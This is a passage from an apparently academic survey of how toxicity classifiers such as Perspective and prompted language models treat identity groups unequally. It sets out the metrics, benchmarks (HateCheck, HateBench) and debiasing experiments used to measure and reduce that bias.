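Both rates are accurate only if the labels are correct. If annotators wrongly marked harmless tweets in AAE as offensive, flagging those tweets does not count as an error, and the measured gap is smaller than the real one. The rates also depend on the threshold above which the operator treats a score as toxic. A classifier with a large gap at a threshold of 0.5 may have almost none at 0.95, because it flags so few texts at the higher threshold.

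### Three scores that need no threshold

AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1.0 means the classifier ranks every toxic text above every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

A single AUC for the whole test set can be high even when the classifier ranks texts about a small group poorly. Borkan and colleagues separate the texts that refer to a group (the subgroup) from the rest (the background) and compute three AUCs. "Positive" here means toxic and "negative" means harmless.

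| Score | Harmless texts from | Toxic texts from | A low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | the group | the group | the classifier confuses harmless and toxic texts about the group |
| Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC | the group | the background | harmless texts about the group score too high |
| Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC | the background | the group | toxic texts about the group score too low |

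Suppose a classifier gives the following scores to 32 invented comments. To keep the example simple, the background comments mention no group at all.

| Comments about | Scores of harmless comments | Scores of toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| No group | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.65, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 |
| Gay people | 0.40, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.88, 0.92, 0.96, 0.98 |
| Deaf people | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 | 0.15, 0.25, 0.45, 0.60 |
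| Muslims | 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.38, 0.48, 0.58, 0.90 |

The BPSN AUC for gay people compares the four harmless comments that mention them with the four toxic background comments, which makes 16 pairs. The toxic comment at 0.65 scores below two of the harmless ones (0.70 and 0.80), and the toxic comment at 0.75 scores below one (0.80). The other 13 pairs are in the right order, so the result is 13 ÷ 16, or 0.81. The same method gives the other AUCs in the table, and the error rates use a threshold of 0.5.

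| Group | FPR | FNR | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay people | 75% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Deaf people | 0% | 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Muslims | 50% | 50% | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each AUC detects one kind of failure. For comments that mention gay people, the classifier ranks every toxic comment above every harmless one, but all the scores are too high. A threshold of 0.85 would separate these comments without error, but it would miss the toxic background comments scored 0.65 and 0.75. Comments that mention deaf people get scores that are too low, so most of the abuse passes. No threshold works for comments that mention Muslims, even one used only for them, because the classifier cannot tell the toxic ones from the harmless ones. Dixon and colleagues' equality differences for false positives and false negatives are both 0.94 here, and those totals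 do not show which error affects which group.

The classifier makes ten mistakes on these 32 comments, so its accuracy is 69%, low enough to suggest a problem. On most sites, though, comments about any one group are a small minority. If the same 24 comments about the three groups appeared among 976 background comments that the classifier judged correctly, its accuracy would be 99%, but it would still flag three of the four harmless comments about gay people.

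Dixon and colleagues had earlier used a single score called pinned AUC, which is the AUC on a mixture of the texts about a group and an equal number drawn from the whole test set. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, explain that this score can overstate or understate bias when groups differ in their share of toxic texts. For example, mixing the invented comments about gay people with an equal number of background comments, half of them toxic, gives a pinned AUC of 0.95. If 90% of the comments about gay people were toxic, with the same spread of scores, it would rise to 0.99, because there would be few harmless comments to rank wrongly. If 10% were toxic, it would fall to 0.90. The BPSN AUC would be 0.81 in every case. Real groups do differ in this way. In the Civil Comments data, 28% of comments that refer to gay or lesbian people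 are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments.

All three AUCs can still miss a shift that is too small to put texts in the wrong order. For this, Borkan and colleagues define the average equality gap, which compares toxic texts with toxic texts, or harmless with harmless:

Average equality gap = ½ − P(a background text scores higher than a text about the group)

The gap runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 means that neither set of texts tends to score higher. In one simulation, scores for a group were slightly too high, and the gap was 0.42 although no AUC fell below 0.99. Such a shift may do no harm if an operator only removes comments above a well-chosen threshold, but it matters if moderators read comments in order of score. None of these measures changes when a group's scores are more spread out but have the same averages and no overlap between toxic and harmless texts.

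Borkan and colleagues used these measures to compare two versions of Perspective on about 77,000 simple sentences built around 50 identity terms. For "gay", the first version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 and a BNSP AUC of 1.00, but a BPSN AUC of 0.57. It nearly always scored toxic sentences with the word above harmless ones with it, yet it scored toxic sentences without the word above harmless ones with it only slightly more often than chance. For "homosexual", the BPSN AUC was 0.43, so the harmless sentence usually got the higher score. By the sixth version, the BPSN AUC had risen to 0.84 for "gay" and 0.91 for "homosexual".

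Real comments revealed more bias than these constructed sentences. Scores were lower and varied more between groups, although mostly the same groups scored worst. Real comments are also harder to sort by group. For example, a search for identity terms would have missed "same-sex marriage" as a reference to gay people, but crowd-workers could mark it.

### Templates and HateCheck

Real comments about two groups also differ in subject and wording, so a gap in the classifier's outputs may come from those differences. Templates, which are sentences with a blank for the identity term, remove this difficulty. An identity swap fills the blank with each group's term in turn and compares the results.

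In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built templates that other researchers now use widely. They interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate, and reviewed earlier research on where classifiers fail. From 59 candidate skills they kept 29 that they could test with a single English text and a clear right answer. Eighteen tests use hateful texts, and the other 11 use harmless texts that closely resemble hateful ones, as "I love immigrants" resembles "I hate immigrants". Five annotators judged every text. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped that text and all others made from the same template, which left 3,728 texts.

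They tested Perspective and two versions of BERT that they had fine-tuned on the Davidson and Founta tweets. They ran Perspective in December 2020, using its "identity attack" score with a cutoff of 50%. The table gives the share of harmless texts that each classifier correctly left unflagged.

| Harmless texts (Röttger and colleagues) | Perspective | BERT, Davidson data | BERT, Founta data |
|---|---|---|---|
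| Neutral mention of a group | 84.1% | 20.6% | 58.7% |
| Praise of a group | 54.0% | 21.7% | 52.9% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 3.8% | 12.8% | 12.0% |
| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | 15.6% | 26.6% | 32.9% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 28.4% | 39.5% | 33.3% |
| Swearing that attacks nobody | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100.0% |

Perspective treated the seven groups almost equally, with an accuracy between 79.6% and 80.8% for each on the templates that differ only in the group named. An auditor who compared only those figures would have passed it, even though it flagged nearly all statements that a group did not deserve to die. SiftNinja, a commercial moderation tool, also had similar accuracy for every group, between 23% and 28%, because it caught just 9% of the hateful texts. A classifier can therefore treat groups equally and still perform badly, so an audit should report error rates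 as well as the gaps between groups.

The BERT models did have gaps in accuracy between groups. The one trained on the Davidson data classified 34.9% of the texts about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for the other groups. The one trained on the Founta data did worst on texts about disabled people, classifying 37.1% correctly. Since the models share a design, the difference between them probably comes from the training data.

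A good result on HateCheck is weaker evidence than a bad one, because it shows only that a classifier lacks certain faults. The texts average nine words and come without the conversation that might change their meaning. They cover seven groups and no combinations of them, such as Black women. Röttger and colleagues also left out humour, because their interviewees did not agree on when a joke is hateful, so the test omits some of the cases that moderators find hardest.

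Since the texts are public, developers can also train on them. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's moderation tool reached an F1 score of 0.999 on HateCheck, and suggests that the tool may have been trained on the texts. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the test to other languages, omits reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. It therefore can't show whether a classifier flags people for reclaiming a slur.

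### Identity swaps in current language models

Many developers now ask a general language model to classify texts instead of training a separate classifier. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four such models in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. On all of HateCheck, their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts) was between 0.953 and 0.966, high enough by the usual standards for any of them to qualify for moderation work.

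Wang and Song then took the 421 templates that exist in identical form for all seven groups, of which 325 are hateful. For each group they calculated an excess error:

Excess error(g) = average over templates of [error on g − average error on the other six groups]

An error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. If a model misses a hateful sentence only when it is about women, that template adds 1 to the total for women and subtracts one sixth from the total for each other group, before averaging. Because the wording is the same for every group, differences in subject matter cannot cause the gap.

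| Model (Wang and Song) | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates with different verdicts for different groups | Excess misses for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 points |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 points |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | close to zero |

The model with the lowest balanced accuracy was the most consistent. Most of the inconsistency in the other three concerned women. Hy4 also missed hateful sentences about immigrants slightly too often, by 2.9 points.

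The explanations the models gave with their verdicts suggest how this happens. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but classified the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates that Wang and Song compared for Hy4. These explanations do not necessarily describe how a model reached its verdict, but a moderator may well see them and act on them.

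Part of this behaviour may be defensible. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, whereas a speaker who says "that trans person" has chosen to mention the group, so a listener may reasonably infer more hostility towards it. This defence does not apply to "Women are just so sickening", which Hy4 also let through.

Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the instructions did not eliminate the excess misses, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. For women, they fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. For immigrants, Hy4's excess misses rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points because the definition mentions national origin but not immigration status. Some of Hy4's explanations gave this omission as the reason for not flagging a sentence.

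Most of the apparent inequality in false positives disappeared when groups were compared on identical templates. GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless texts about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of the 13 texts it wrongly flagged contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On identical templates, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8. The interval is wide because only 96 of the shared templates are harmless. This comparison changes the explanation for the errors, but Black users who reclaim a slur would still lose their posts.

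Some of the errors may be due to the benchmark. All four models misclassified the same 26 texts, compared with about three expected if their errors were independent. Of the 26, 24 abuse an individual or an unprotected group, as in "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels such abuse as not hateful, but the models apparently classify a broader range of abuse as hate speech.

Wang and Song regard the gap for women as structural, since one of the BERT models in the original HateCheck study had it too. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because Perspective did not have the gap in 2020 and MiniMax barely has it now. All four models they tested come from Chinese providers, the texts are English templates, and they tried only one added definition. How often the same thing happens with real posts is unknown.

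### HateBench and its replication

Text written by language models is longer and more varied than template sentences, and a researcher can still request equal amounts for each group. For HateBenchSet, Shen and colleagues asked six models to write favourable, neutral and hostile statements about each group, sometimes with instructions designed to bypass the models' safeguards. Three of the researchers labelled the results by hand.

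Perspective's F1 score ranged from 0.667 for texts about gay people to 0.933 for texts about Christians. But on comments written by people, it did better for gay people (0.804) than for straight people (0.757), so the ranking of groups depended on who wrote the test. It is also impossible to tell from a low F1 score alone whether a classifier flags too much or too little.

To find out which words mattered most, Shen and colleagues replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and recorded how the score changed. "Gay" had the most influence on scores from Perspective, OpenAI's moderation tool and TweetHate, a classifier trained on 13 Twitter datasets. This is a reason to look closer, but it does not prove bias, because hate speech needs a target and removing the target from a hateful sentence should lower its score.

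Becker, Jongen and colleagues repeated Shen and colleagues' study in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (September 2026). They generated new texts with the same six models and three newer ones, and ran nine detectors on both the old and the new texts. Overall results on the old texts were close to the original results, but eight of the nine detectors did very badly on texts about gay people. Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, so about 85% of its flags were wrong. One text that detectors wrongly flagged begins "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight".

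The direction of the error fits everything else known about Perspective, but neither dataset has enough texts to produce 508 false positives. The new one contains 314 texts about gay people, of which about 175 are harmless, and the original has only about 230 texts per group on average. Becker and colleagues did not find the problem when they reran the test on the original study's results, and they blame their own thresholds, which they had chosen to maximise each detector's overall F1 score. But no threshold can produce more false positives than there are harmless texts. The researchers may have included texts from another source or counted some texts more than once. Until someone resolves this, the figure is a reason to rerun the test, but it can't be used as an error rate.

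The labels are another weakness, because Becker and colleagues could not label the new texts by hand and used GPT-5-mini instead. On the original texts, the model's labels matched the human ones 86.4% of the time, and 748 of the 1,066 mismatches were harmless texts that it labelled hateful. Its performance also varied by group, with an F1 score of 0.959 for texts about Christians and 0.761 for texts about Black people. A gap between groups measured against these labels therefore combines the detector's bias with GPT-5-mini's.

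### Perspective as the yardstick

Most of this research tests Perspective itself. Other research often uses it as a measuring tool, which makes its errors harder to notice. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers. Some used Perspective to filter training data or evaluate language models, another 83 used it as a baseline for comparison with other classifiers, and 50 used it to measure online discussion.

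This will have to stop after 31 December 2026, when Jigsaw will shut down the service, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. It says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind.

Even while Perspective was running, its scores for the same text could change. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, often without telling users, who could not choose to keep an older version. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored texts that others had scored earlier and found the 49% drop in toxic RealToxicityPrompts prompts mentioned above. A corpus filter with the same threshold of 0.5 would have removed about half as many of these texts as before, without anyone changing the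 filter.

Retraining Perspective also distorts comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark that then covered 37 language models, scored each model's output with Perspective when it added the model, and kept that score. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs, the toxicity scores of 13 models changed, which moved 24 models up or down the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd, although the model itself had not changed. Similarly, if a developer compares a new detoxified model with results published two years earlier, the difference may come from Jigsaw's update to Perspective rather than from the detoxification.

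Findings about bias go out of date for the same reason. The BPSN AUC for "gay" rose from 0.57 in the first version of Perspective to 0.84 in the sixth, so an audit of the first is little use for judging the sixth. Retraining to fix such faults is desirable, but it causes problems when the versions aren't numbered. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' outputs with the date of scoring, and rescore older outputs before comparing them with new ones. For a continuing benchmark, they advise rescoring a fixed set of texts each time a model is added, and rescoring all earlier results if those scores have changed.

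Using the same classifier to filter the training data and evaluate the resulting model distorts the measurement in another way. Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts, of which 20 are abusive and 50 are harmless texts about gay people that the classifier wrongly flags. The developer filters the corpus with the same classifier and trains again. The new model still writes 20 abusive texts, but only 5 of the harmless ones, because its training data contained so few similar texts. The number of flagged texts falls from 70 to 25. The developer reports a 64% reduction in toxicity, although the model is just as abusive and has largely stopped writing about gay people. Human raters, or a classifier with different training data, could expose the mistake.

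Changing to another tool does not guarantee that independence. Hartmann and colleagues note that Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's datasets, so it probably shares some of Perspective's errors. It also covers only seven languages, to Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI's moderation service is free, as Perspective was, and the company can likewise change the model behind it. Guardrails such as Llama Guard let the operator define harmful content, which helps in adapting to context but makes results depend on the exact wording of the instructions. Perspective's record may look worse than its rivals' partly because Jigsaw published more about it, as Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge.

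A released archive of Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets allows comparisons with older work. It contains scores and record numbers but not the texts, so researchers have to obtain those from the original datasets, and some posts may have disappeared. They can then run a new classifier on the remaining texts to see where its scores differ from Perspective's. The archive has no scores for new texts, so a developer who wants Perspective's scores for a model's own outputs has to collect them before the service closes.

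## Finding the source of a classifier's bias and reducing it

Since about 2019, developers have usually built toxicity classifiers by fine-tuning a pretrained language model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, on labelled comments. If the classifier flags "I am a gay man" as toxic, it may have learned to associate "gay" with toxicity either from those comments or during pretraining. The source affects the cost of fixing the bias, because a developer can edit the comment dataset but can rarely afford to pretrain a new model.

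### Pretrained model or fine-tuning data

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested the "bias transfer hypothesis" that stereotypes a model learns in pretraining carry over into the task it is fine-tuned for. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from online biographies and, separately, to classify the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues had used. To measure bias before fine-tuning, they had the model complete short sentences about 50 identity groups and scored how negative its most likely words were. After fine-tuning, they compared the false positive rate for each identity term with the overall rate. Their printed formula counts missed toxic comments instead, apparently by mistake, since the text describes false positives throughout.

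They then intervened at both stages. Before fine-tuning, they added random noise to the model's word representations or skipped pretraining. For the biographies, they also used SentDebias, which finds the directions in a model's representations that correspond to gender and subtracts them. SentDebias reduced the stereotypes they measured in the pretrained model, but the classifier still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often from biographies with "he" as from those with "she". They also changed the fine-tuning data by deleting Wikipedia comments that mentioned identity terms. The table shows how closely the bias for each term after an intervention matched its bias in the ordinary classifier.

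| Pretraining | Comments with identity terms | Correlation with the original bias |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Toxic ones deleted | 0.99 |
| Yes | All deleted | 0.93 |
| No | All kept | 0.64 |
| No | All deleted | 0.09 (not significant) |

Steed and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning data matters more than pretraining. The table supports a slightly different reading, that either source can produce much of the pattern by itself. The pattern disappeared only when both were removed, so an experiment that removes just one will tend to make that one look unimportant. The pretrained model classified the single word "gay" as toxic, and they suspect it would do so even if the word never appeared in the fine-tuning data. Without pretraining, a few comments containing such a term were enough to produce the same biases.

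The table's evidence is limited in two ways. First, the classifier without pretraining was only 67.4% accurate, while one that flagged nothing would have been about 90% accurate. Second, a high correlation means that the same terms remain the worst affected, but the errors may still have become rarer. Steed and colleagues estimated that, for the pretrained model, deleting 10% of a term's mentions was associated with a 7.2% fall in the false positive rate for that term.

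They also compared the two sources statistically. The false positive rate was 3.7% higher when the pretrained model's associations with a term were more negative by 0.1 (one standard deviation), and 6.3% higher when toxic mentions of the term were 10% more prevalent in the fine-tuning data. Because the two sources are measured on different scales, these figures alone are not enough to tell which is stronger.

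Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) repeated the experiments with BERT in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*. Balancing the number of men's and women's biographies in each occupation left the bias almost unchanged, and deleting identity terms from the Wikipedia comments reduced it only in a model without pretraining. These results are nearly the opposite of the claim in the abstract that even slight changes to how often words occur together in the fine-tuning data have a significant effect on bias.

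One other change to the data did reduce bias on the occupation task. Baksi and colleagues searched BERT's representations for words close to "he" and "she", and deleted the 75 closest that were common in the biographies. The pretrained model's bias then fell for every occupation. This suggests that deleting "gay" or "Muslim" from toxicity data is not enough if related words such as "pride" or "mosque" remain, although Baksi and colleagues did not test that. Deleting so many words would also remove much of what a classifier needs to recognise an attack on a group.

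Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa classifiers on Civil Comments and compared three possible sources of bias. One was stereotypes in the pretrained model. The other two were differences between groups in the data, either in the share of comments that were toxic, which they call sample bias, or in the number of comments, which they call overamplification bias. They measured unfairness as the gap in false positive rate, true positive rate or AUC between marginalised and other groups.

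Pretrained models with higher scores on CrowS-Pairs, a common stereotype test, were less fair after fine-tuning, but those with higher scores on another test, SEAT, were fairer. Elsafoury and colleagues argue that earlier researchers missed the link between stereotypes in pretrained models and the fairness of the resulting classifiers because their test data contained unequal numbers of comments about each group. Even so, removing stereotypes with SentDebias before fine-tuning mostly did not make the classifiers fairer, which agrees with Steed and colleagues' result.

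They consider overamplification a stronger influence than sample bias in the data, but the correlations cannot establish this. In ALBERT, the false positive gap correlated at 0.988 with overamplification and at 0.984 with sample bias. In BERT, it correlated with neither. Each correlation uses only three data points, one each for gender, race and religion. Their experiments on reducing bias, described below, are better evidence.

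The best evidence that a classifier's bias can come from its pretrained model is from Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. To test whether text that is not openly hateful could also cause bias, they further trained four copies of RoBERTa, each on one type of text: left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums or right-leaning Reddit forums. They used a classifier to remove potentially hateful passages from this text, to avoid creating hateful models, and then fine-tuned all four copies on the same hate speech data. The table gives each fine-tuned copy's score on hate speech aimed at six of the ten groups they tested.

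| Target of the hate speech (Feng and colleagues) | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Muslims | 90.0 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

The models with left-leaning training did better on hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people. Feng and colleagues add that the right-leaning ones tended to do better for dominant groups such as men and white people. For men, this is true only of the news model, as the right-leaning Reddit model scored lowest of the four. The differences between models are small. Across all ten groups, a group's score varied by 0.9 to 3.2 points between models, less than the 4.3 to 6.0 points by which each model's scores varied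 between groups. The larger differences between groups must come from something the four models share, such as the fine-tuning data, the original RoBERTa or the difficulty of the test examples.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. An effect of one to three points is compatible with the finding that changes before fine-tuning leave the overall pattern mostly intact. The studies also measured different things: Steed and colleagues counted false positives for identity terms, while Feng and colleagues tested how well classifiers handled hate speech against each group. A developer has good reason to start with the fine-tuning data but shouldn't expect deletions alone to work. To check a particular system, the developer can fine-tune two pretrained models on each of two datasets and see whether changing the model or the data affects the gaps more.

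Most of these experiments used models with 110 to 125 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Developers who prompt a general language model to classify comments have no fine-tuning data of their own to correct. They can rewrite the instructions, but in Wang and Song's 2026 tests, adding a definition of hate speech did not eliminate the models' excess misses for women. Their other options are to choose another model or start fine-tuning.

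### How many training runs a comparison needs

Two classifiers trained on the same data can differ in fairness by chance, because fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the starting values of the new output layer. A number called the random seed determines these choices. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned more than a dozen models, with 12 million to 400 million parameters, on Civil Comments and HateXplain. They measured fairness with equalized odds, which compares comments that mention religion, race or gender with comments that do not. It is the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate between the two groups.

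They found that fairness can vary more than accuracy from one random seed to another. Fairness can also keep improving with more fine-tuning data after accuracy has levelled off, so a developer who stops collecting data at that point may stop too early. Model size explained little of the variation in fairness. However, their main comparisons grouped all religions together, so these would not reveal a classifier that treats Muslims worse than Christians.

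A classifier's measured bias can vary widely between training runs. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa on half of the Gab Hate Corpus and tested it on harmless New York Times sentences that mention identity groups. The classifier's F1 score on Gab posts was 37.9, give or take 2.5 points between runs. It correctly left 68.6% of the news sentences unflagged, give or take 20 points.

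A standard rule of thumb gives the number of runs needed for each version of a classifier:

n ≈ 16 × (s ÷ d)²

Here s is the standard deviation of the fairness measure between runs, and d is the smallest difference the developer wants to detect. With n runs of each version, a real difference of d has about an 80% chance of being statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If s is 20 points, as in the Gab example, detecting a 10-point improvement takes about 64 runs per version. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned on the full corpus, s was 7.3 points, so detecting the same improvement would take about nine. Comparing one run before a repair with one run after it cannot show whether the repair worked, unless the effect is very large.

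### Adding harmless examples

The oldest repair is to add harmless examples that contain identity terms. Dixon and colleagues did this after finding too few such comments in their data, and reported that it reduced the bias without compromising the model's overall quality.

The number of added examples can be modest. By the earlier estimate, the training set has about 370 toxic and 270 harmless comments containing the word "gay". Lowering the toxic share from 58% to the overall rate of 9.6% would take 370 × 0.904 ÷ 0.096, or about 3,480 harmless comments, so about 3,200 would have to be added, equal to 2.5% of the training set. By the same calculation, "bisexual" would need no added comments, even though only about 38 contain it, so a developer should set a minimum number of examples for each term as well as a target toxic share.

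If the new examples all come from encyclopedia articles, the classifier may learn that "gay" is harmless in formal prose but still flag it in an informal comment.

Dixon and colleagues tested this method before BERT existed, so their result does not show that it works on pretrained models. Deleting comments failed in Steed and colleagues' experiments, but that is not a strong reason to doubt that adding harmless examples would work. Deletion only withholds evidence about a word, while harmless examples give the model evidence against the association it already has.

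### Swapping identities and equalising toxic shares

Another approach is to make the classifier treat a sentence the same way whichever group it names. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, started from a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as nontoxic. They proposed a way to measure such differences and three ways to reduce them. One, blindness, hides the identity term from the classifier. This removes the bias attached to the word itself, but the classifier can no longer use the term to recognize sentences that are hateful only because of the group they name.

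A developer can balance the data without removing identity terms by copying each comment about one group, swapping in the names of the other groups, and giving the copies the same label. Elsafoury and colleagues first tried to make these copies with a language model, but it did not change the identity words consistently and did poorly on race and religion. They then used word lists for race and religion and a ready-made tool for gender that also changes pronouns. In the resulting data, each group appears in the same contexts equally often.

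They compared this with equalising the share of toxic comments across groups by replacing words in existing toxic comments to generate more, until roughly half the comments about every group were toxic. They also tried both methods together, and SentDebias before and after fine-tuning. The table shows the gap they measured between religious groups for ALBERT.

| ALBERT, religion (Elsafoury and colleagues) | AUC | False positive gap | True positive gap | AUC gap |
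|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.847 | 0.010 | 0.109 | 0.020 |
| SentDebias before fine-tuning | 0.837 | 0.019 | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| SentDebias after fine-tuning | 0.507 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Identity-swapped copies | 0.848 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Equal toxic shares | 0.816 | 0.030 | 0.058 | 0 |
| Both data repairs | 0.803 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Identity-swapped copies worked best, improving fairness in seven of the nine combinations of three models and three attributes. The exceptions were race in BERT and RoBERTa, where the AUC gap narrowed but at least one gap in error rates widened. In RoBERTa, the gap in false positive rates rose from 0.003 to 0.018. Overall performance improved slightly in all three models, most in RoBERTa, whose AUC rose from 0.851 to 0.873.

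Part of this success may come from the test set, which Elsafoury and colleagues built with the same kind of swaps as the training copies. A classifier can score well on it by handling swapped sentences, but natural comments about two groups differ in more than the group's name. Some swaps also produce sentences that few people would write. One original comment accuses men of lying to the police about domestic violence, so its copy accuses women of the same thing. An insult that relies on a stereotype of Muslims may make no sense about Christians, but its copy keeps the label "toxic".

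Equalising the share of toxic comments across groups narrowed the AUC gap in most cases but made the models flag more harmless comments. Overall AUC fell in all three models. In ALBERT, the false positive gap between religious groups tripled, although the AUC gap disappeared. The likely cause is that the proportion of toxic comments rose from between 5% and 20% to about half for every group, so the models learned to predict toxicity much more often. A developer could instead equalise the shares at their original level by adding harmless comments. Elsafoury and colleagues did not test this, so their result is evidence only against the balancing method they used.

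With both data repairs together, the gaps were small, but ALBERT and RoBERTa again produced more false positives. Equal false positive rates do little to help users if the classifier flags more of everyone's harmless comments. SentDebias after fine-tuning was an extreme case of the same problem. It closed most of the gaps, but the classifier's AUC was 0.507, so it could barely distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones.

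### Automatic debiasing and relabelling

The repairs so far assume that the labels are right. If annotators have marked harmless tweets in AAE as abusive, adding or copying examples can spread the mistake. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used the Founta tweets to test whether two kinds of automatic method could correct for this. Both kinds had worked well on other language tasks.

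One kind of debiasing method trains two models together. The first uses only the suspect features, such as a count of swear words or the probability that a tweet is in African American English (AAE). The second uses the whole text, and the training encourages it to rely on patterns that those features don't account for. The developer then discards the first model. The version aimed at swear words greatly reduced false positives on tweets containing them, but overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%, and the false positive rate on harmless tweets that mention a minority group rose from 10.2% to 14.0%.

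The other kind of method removes training examples that a model finds too easy, because these may be the ones it classifies using a superficial clue. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the hardest third of the tweets, the correlation between the toxic label and the mention of a minority group fell from 0.045 to 0.008. The resulting classifier made fewer false positives on tweets that mention these groups and stayed about as accurate, but it improved little on swear words. When they kept only the easiest third, the correlation rose to 0.077, yet the classifier still made fewer false positives on tweets with identity terms, though its F1 scores fell. A weaker correlation in the data therefore doesn't guarantee a fairer classifier, so an auditor has to test the model itself.

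Neither kind of method eliminated dialect bias. The "debiased" classifiers still flagged tweets in African American English disproportionately, and they still rated tweets by Black authors as more toxic than tweets by white authors, even when the link between dialect and toxicity was reduced.

Zhou and colleagues had more success by changing the labels. They used OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate AAE tweets labelled toxic into white-aligned English. If their classifier judged the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. A classifier trained on the relabelled data showed less bias against the dialect and against Black authors. They conclude that relabelling works better than debiasing a model trained on faulty labels.

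They present this only as a proof of concept. A translation may leave out a real insult, and the method would then label an abusive tweet harmless. It also judges AAE tweets by how they sound in another dialect, using a classifier trained on the same faulty labels. Human relabelling avoids these problems but costs more. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, workers who saw a tweet's likely dialect marked fewer AAE tweets as potentially offensive. Developers could give relabellers the same information and limit the cost by sending them only the AAE tweets labelled toxic. They would also need to check a sample of the tweets labelled harmless, because correcting errors in only one direction can hide real abuse.

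### Debiasing an upstream model first

The methods described so far have to be applied again for each new dataset. Jin and colleagues tested whether reducing bias once would still help after later fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset with a method for reducing bias, removed its output layer, and fine-tuned the rest on another dataset without any further bias reduction.

For identity terms, their method penalises the model for relying on the term:

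Training loss = classification loss + α × sum over identity terms of (change in the prediction when the term is removed)²

The constant α sets the weight of the penalty. If removing "Muslim" from a harmless sentence changes the score a lot, the penalty is large, and training pushes the model to rely more on the other words. For dialect, they also used adversarial training, in which a second classifier learns to identify the dialect from the model's internal representation while the model learns to prevent this.

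The table compares this method with repairing the final classifier directly and with ordinary transfer, in which the model also learns from two datasets in turn but is not repaired. The third column of figures shows the share of harmless New York Times sentences that the classifier left unflagged.

| Final dataset | Repair (Jin and colleagues) | F1 | False positive equality difference on templates | News sentences left unflagged |
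|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | None | 49.6 | 20.0 | 72.1% |
| Gab | Direct | 43.4 | 4.2 | 81.2% |
| Gab | None, after training on Stormfront | 47.8 | 14.0 | 66.7% |
| Gab | On Stormfront only | 49.9 | 12.2 | 75.3% |
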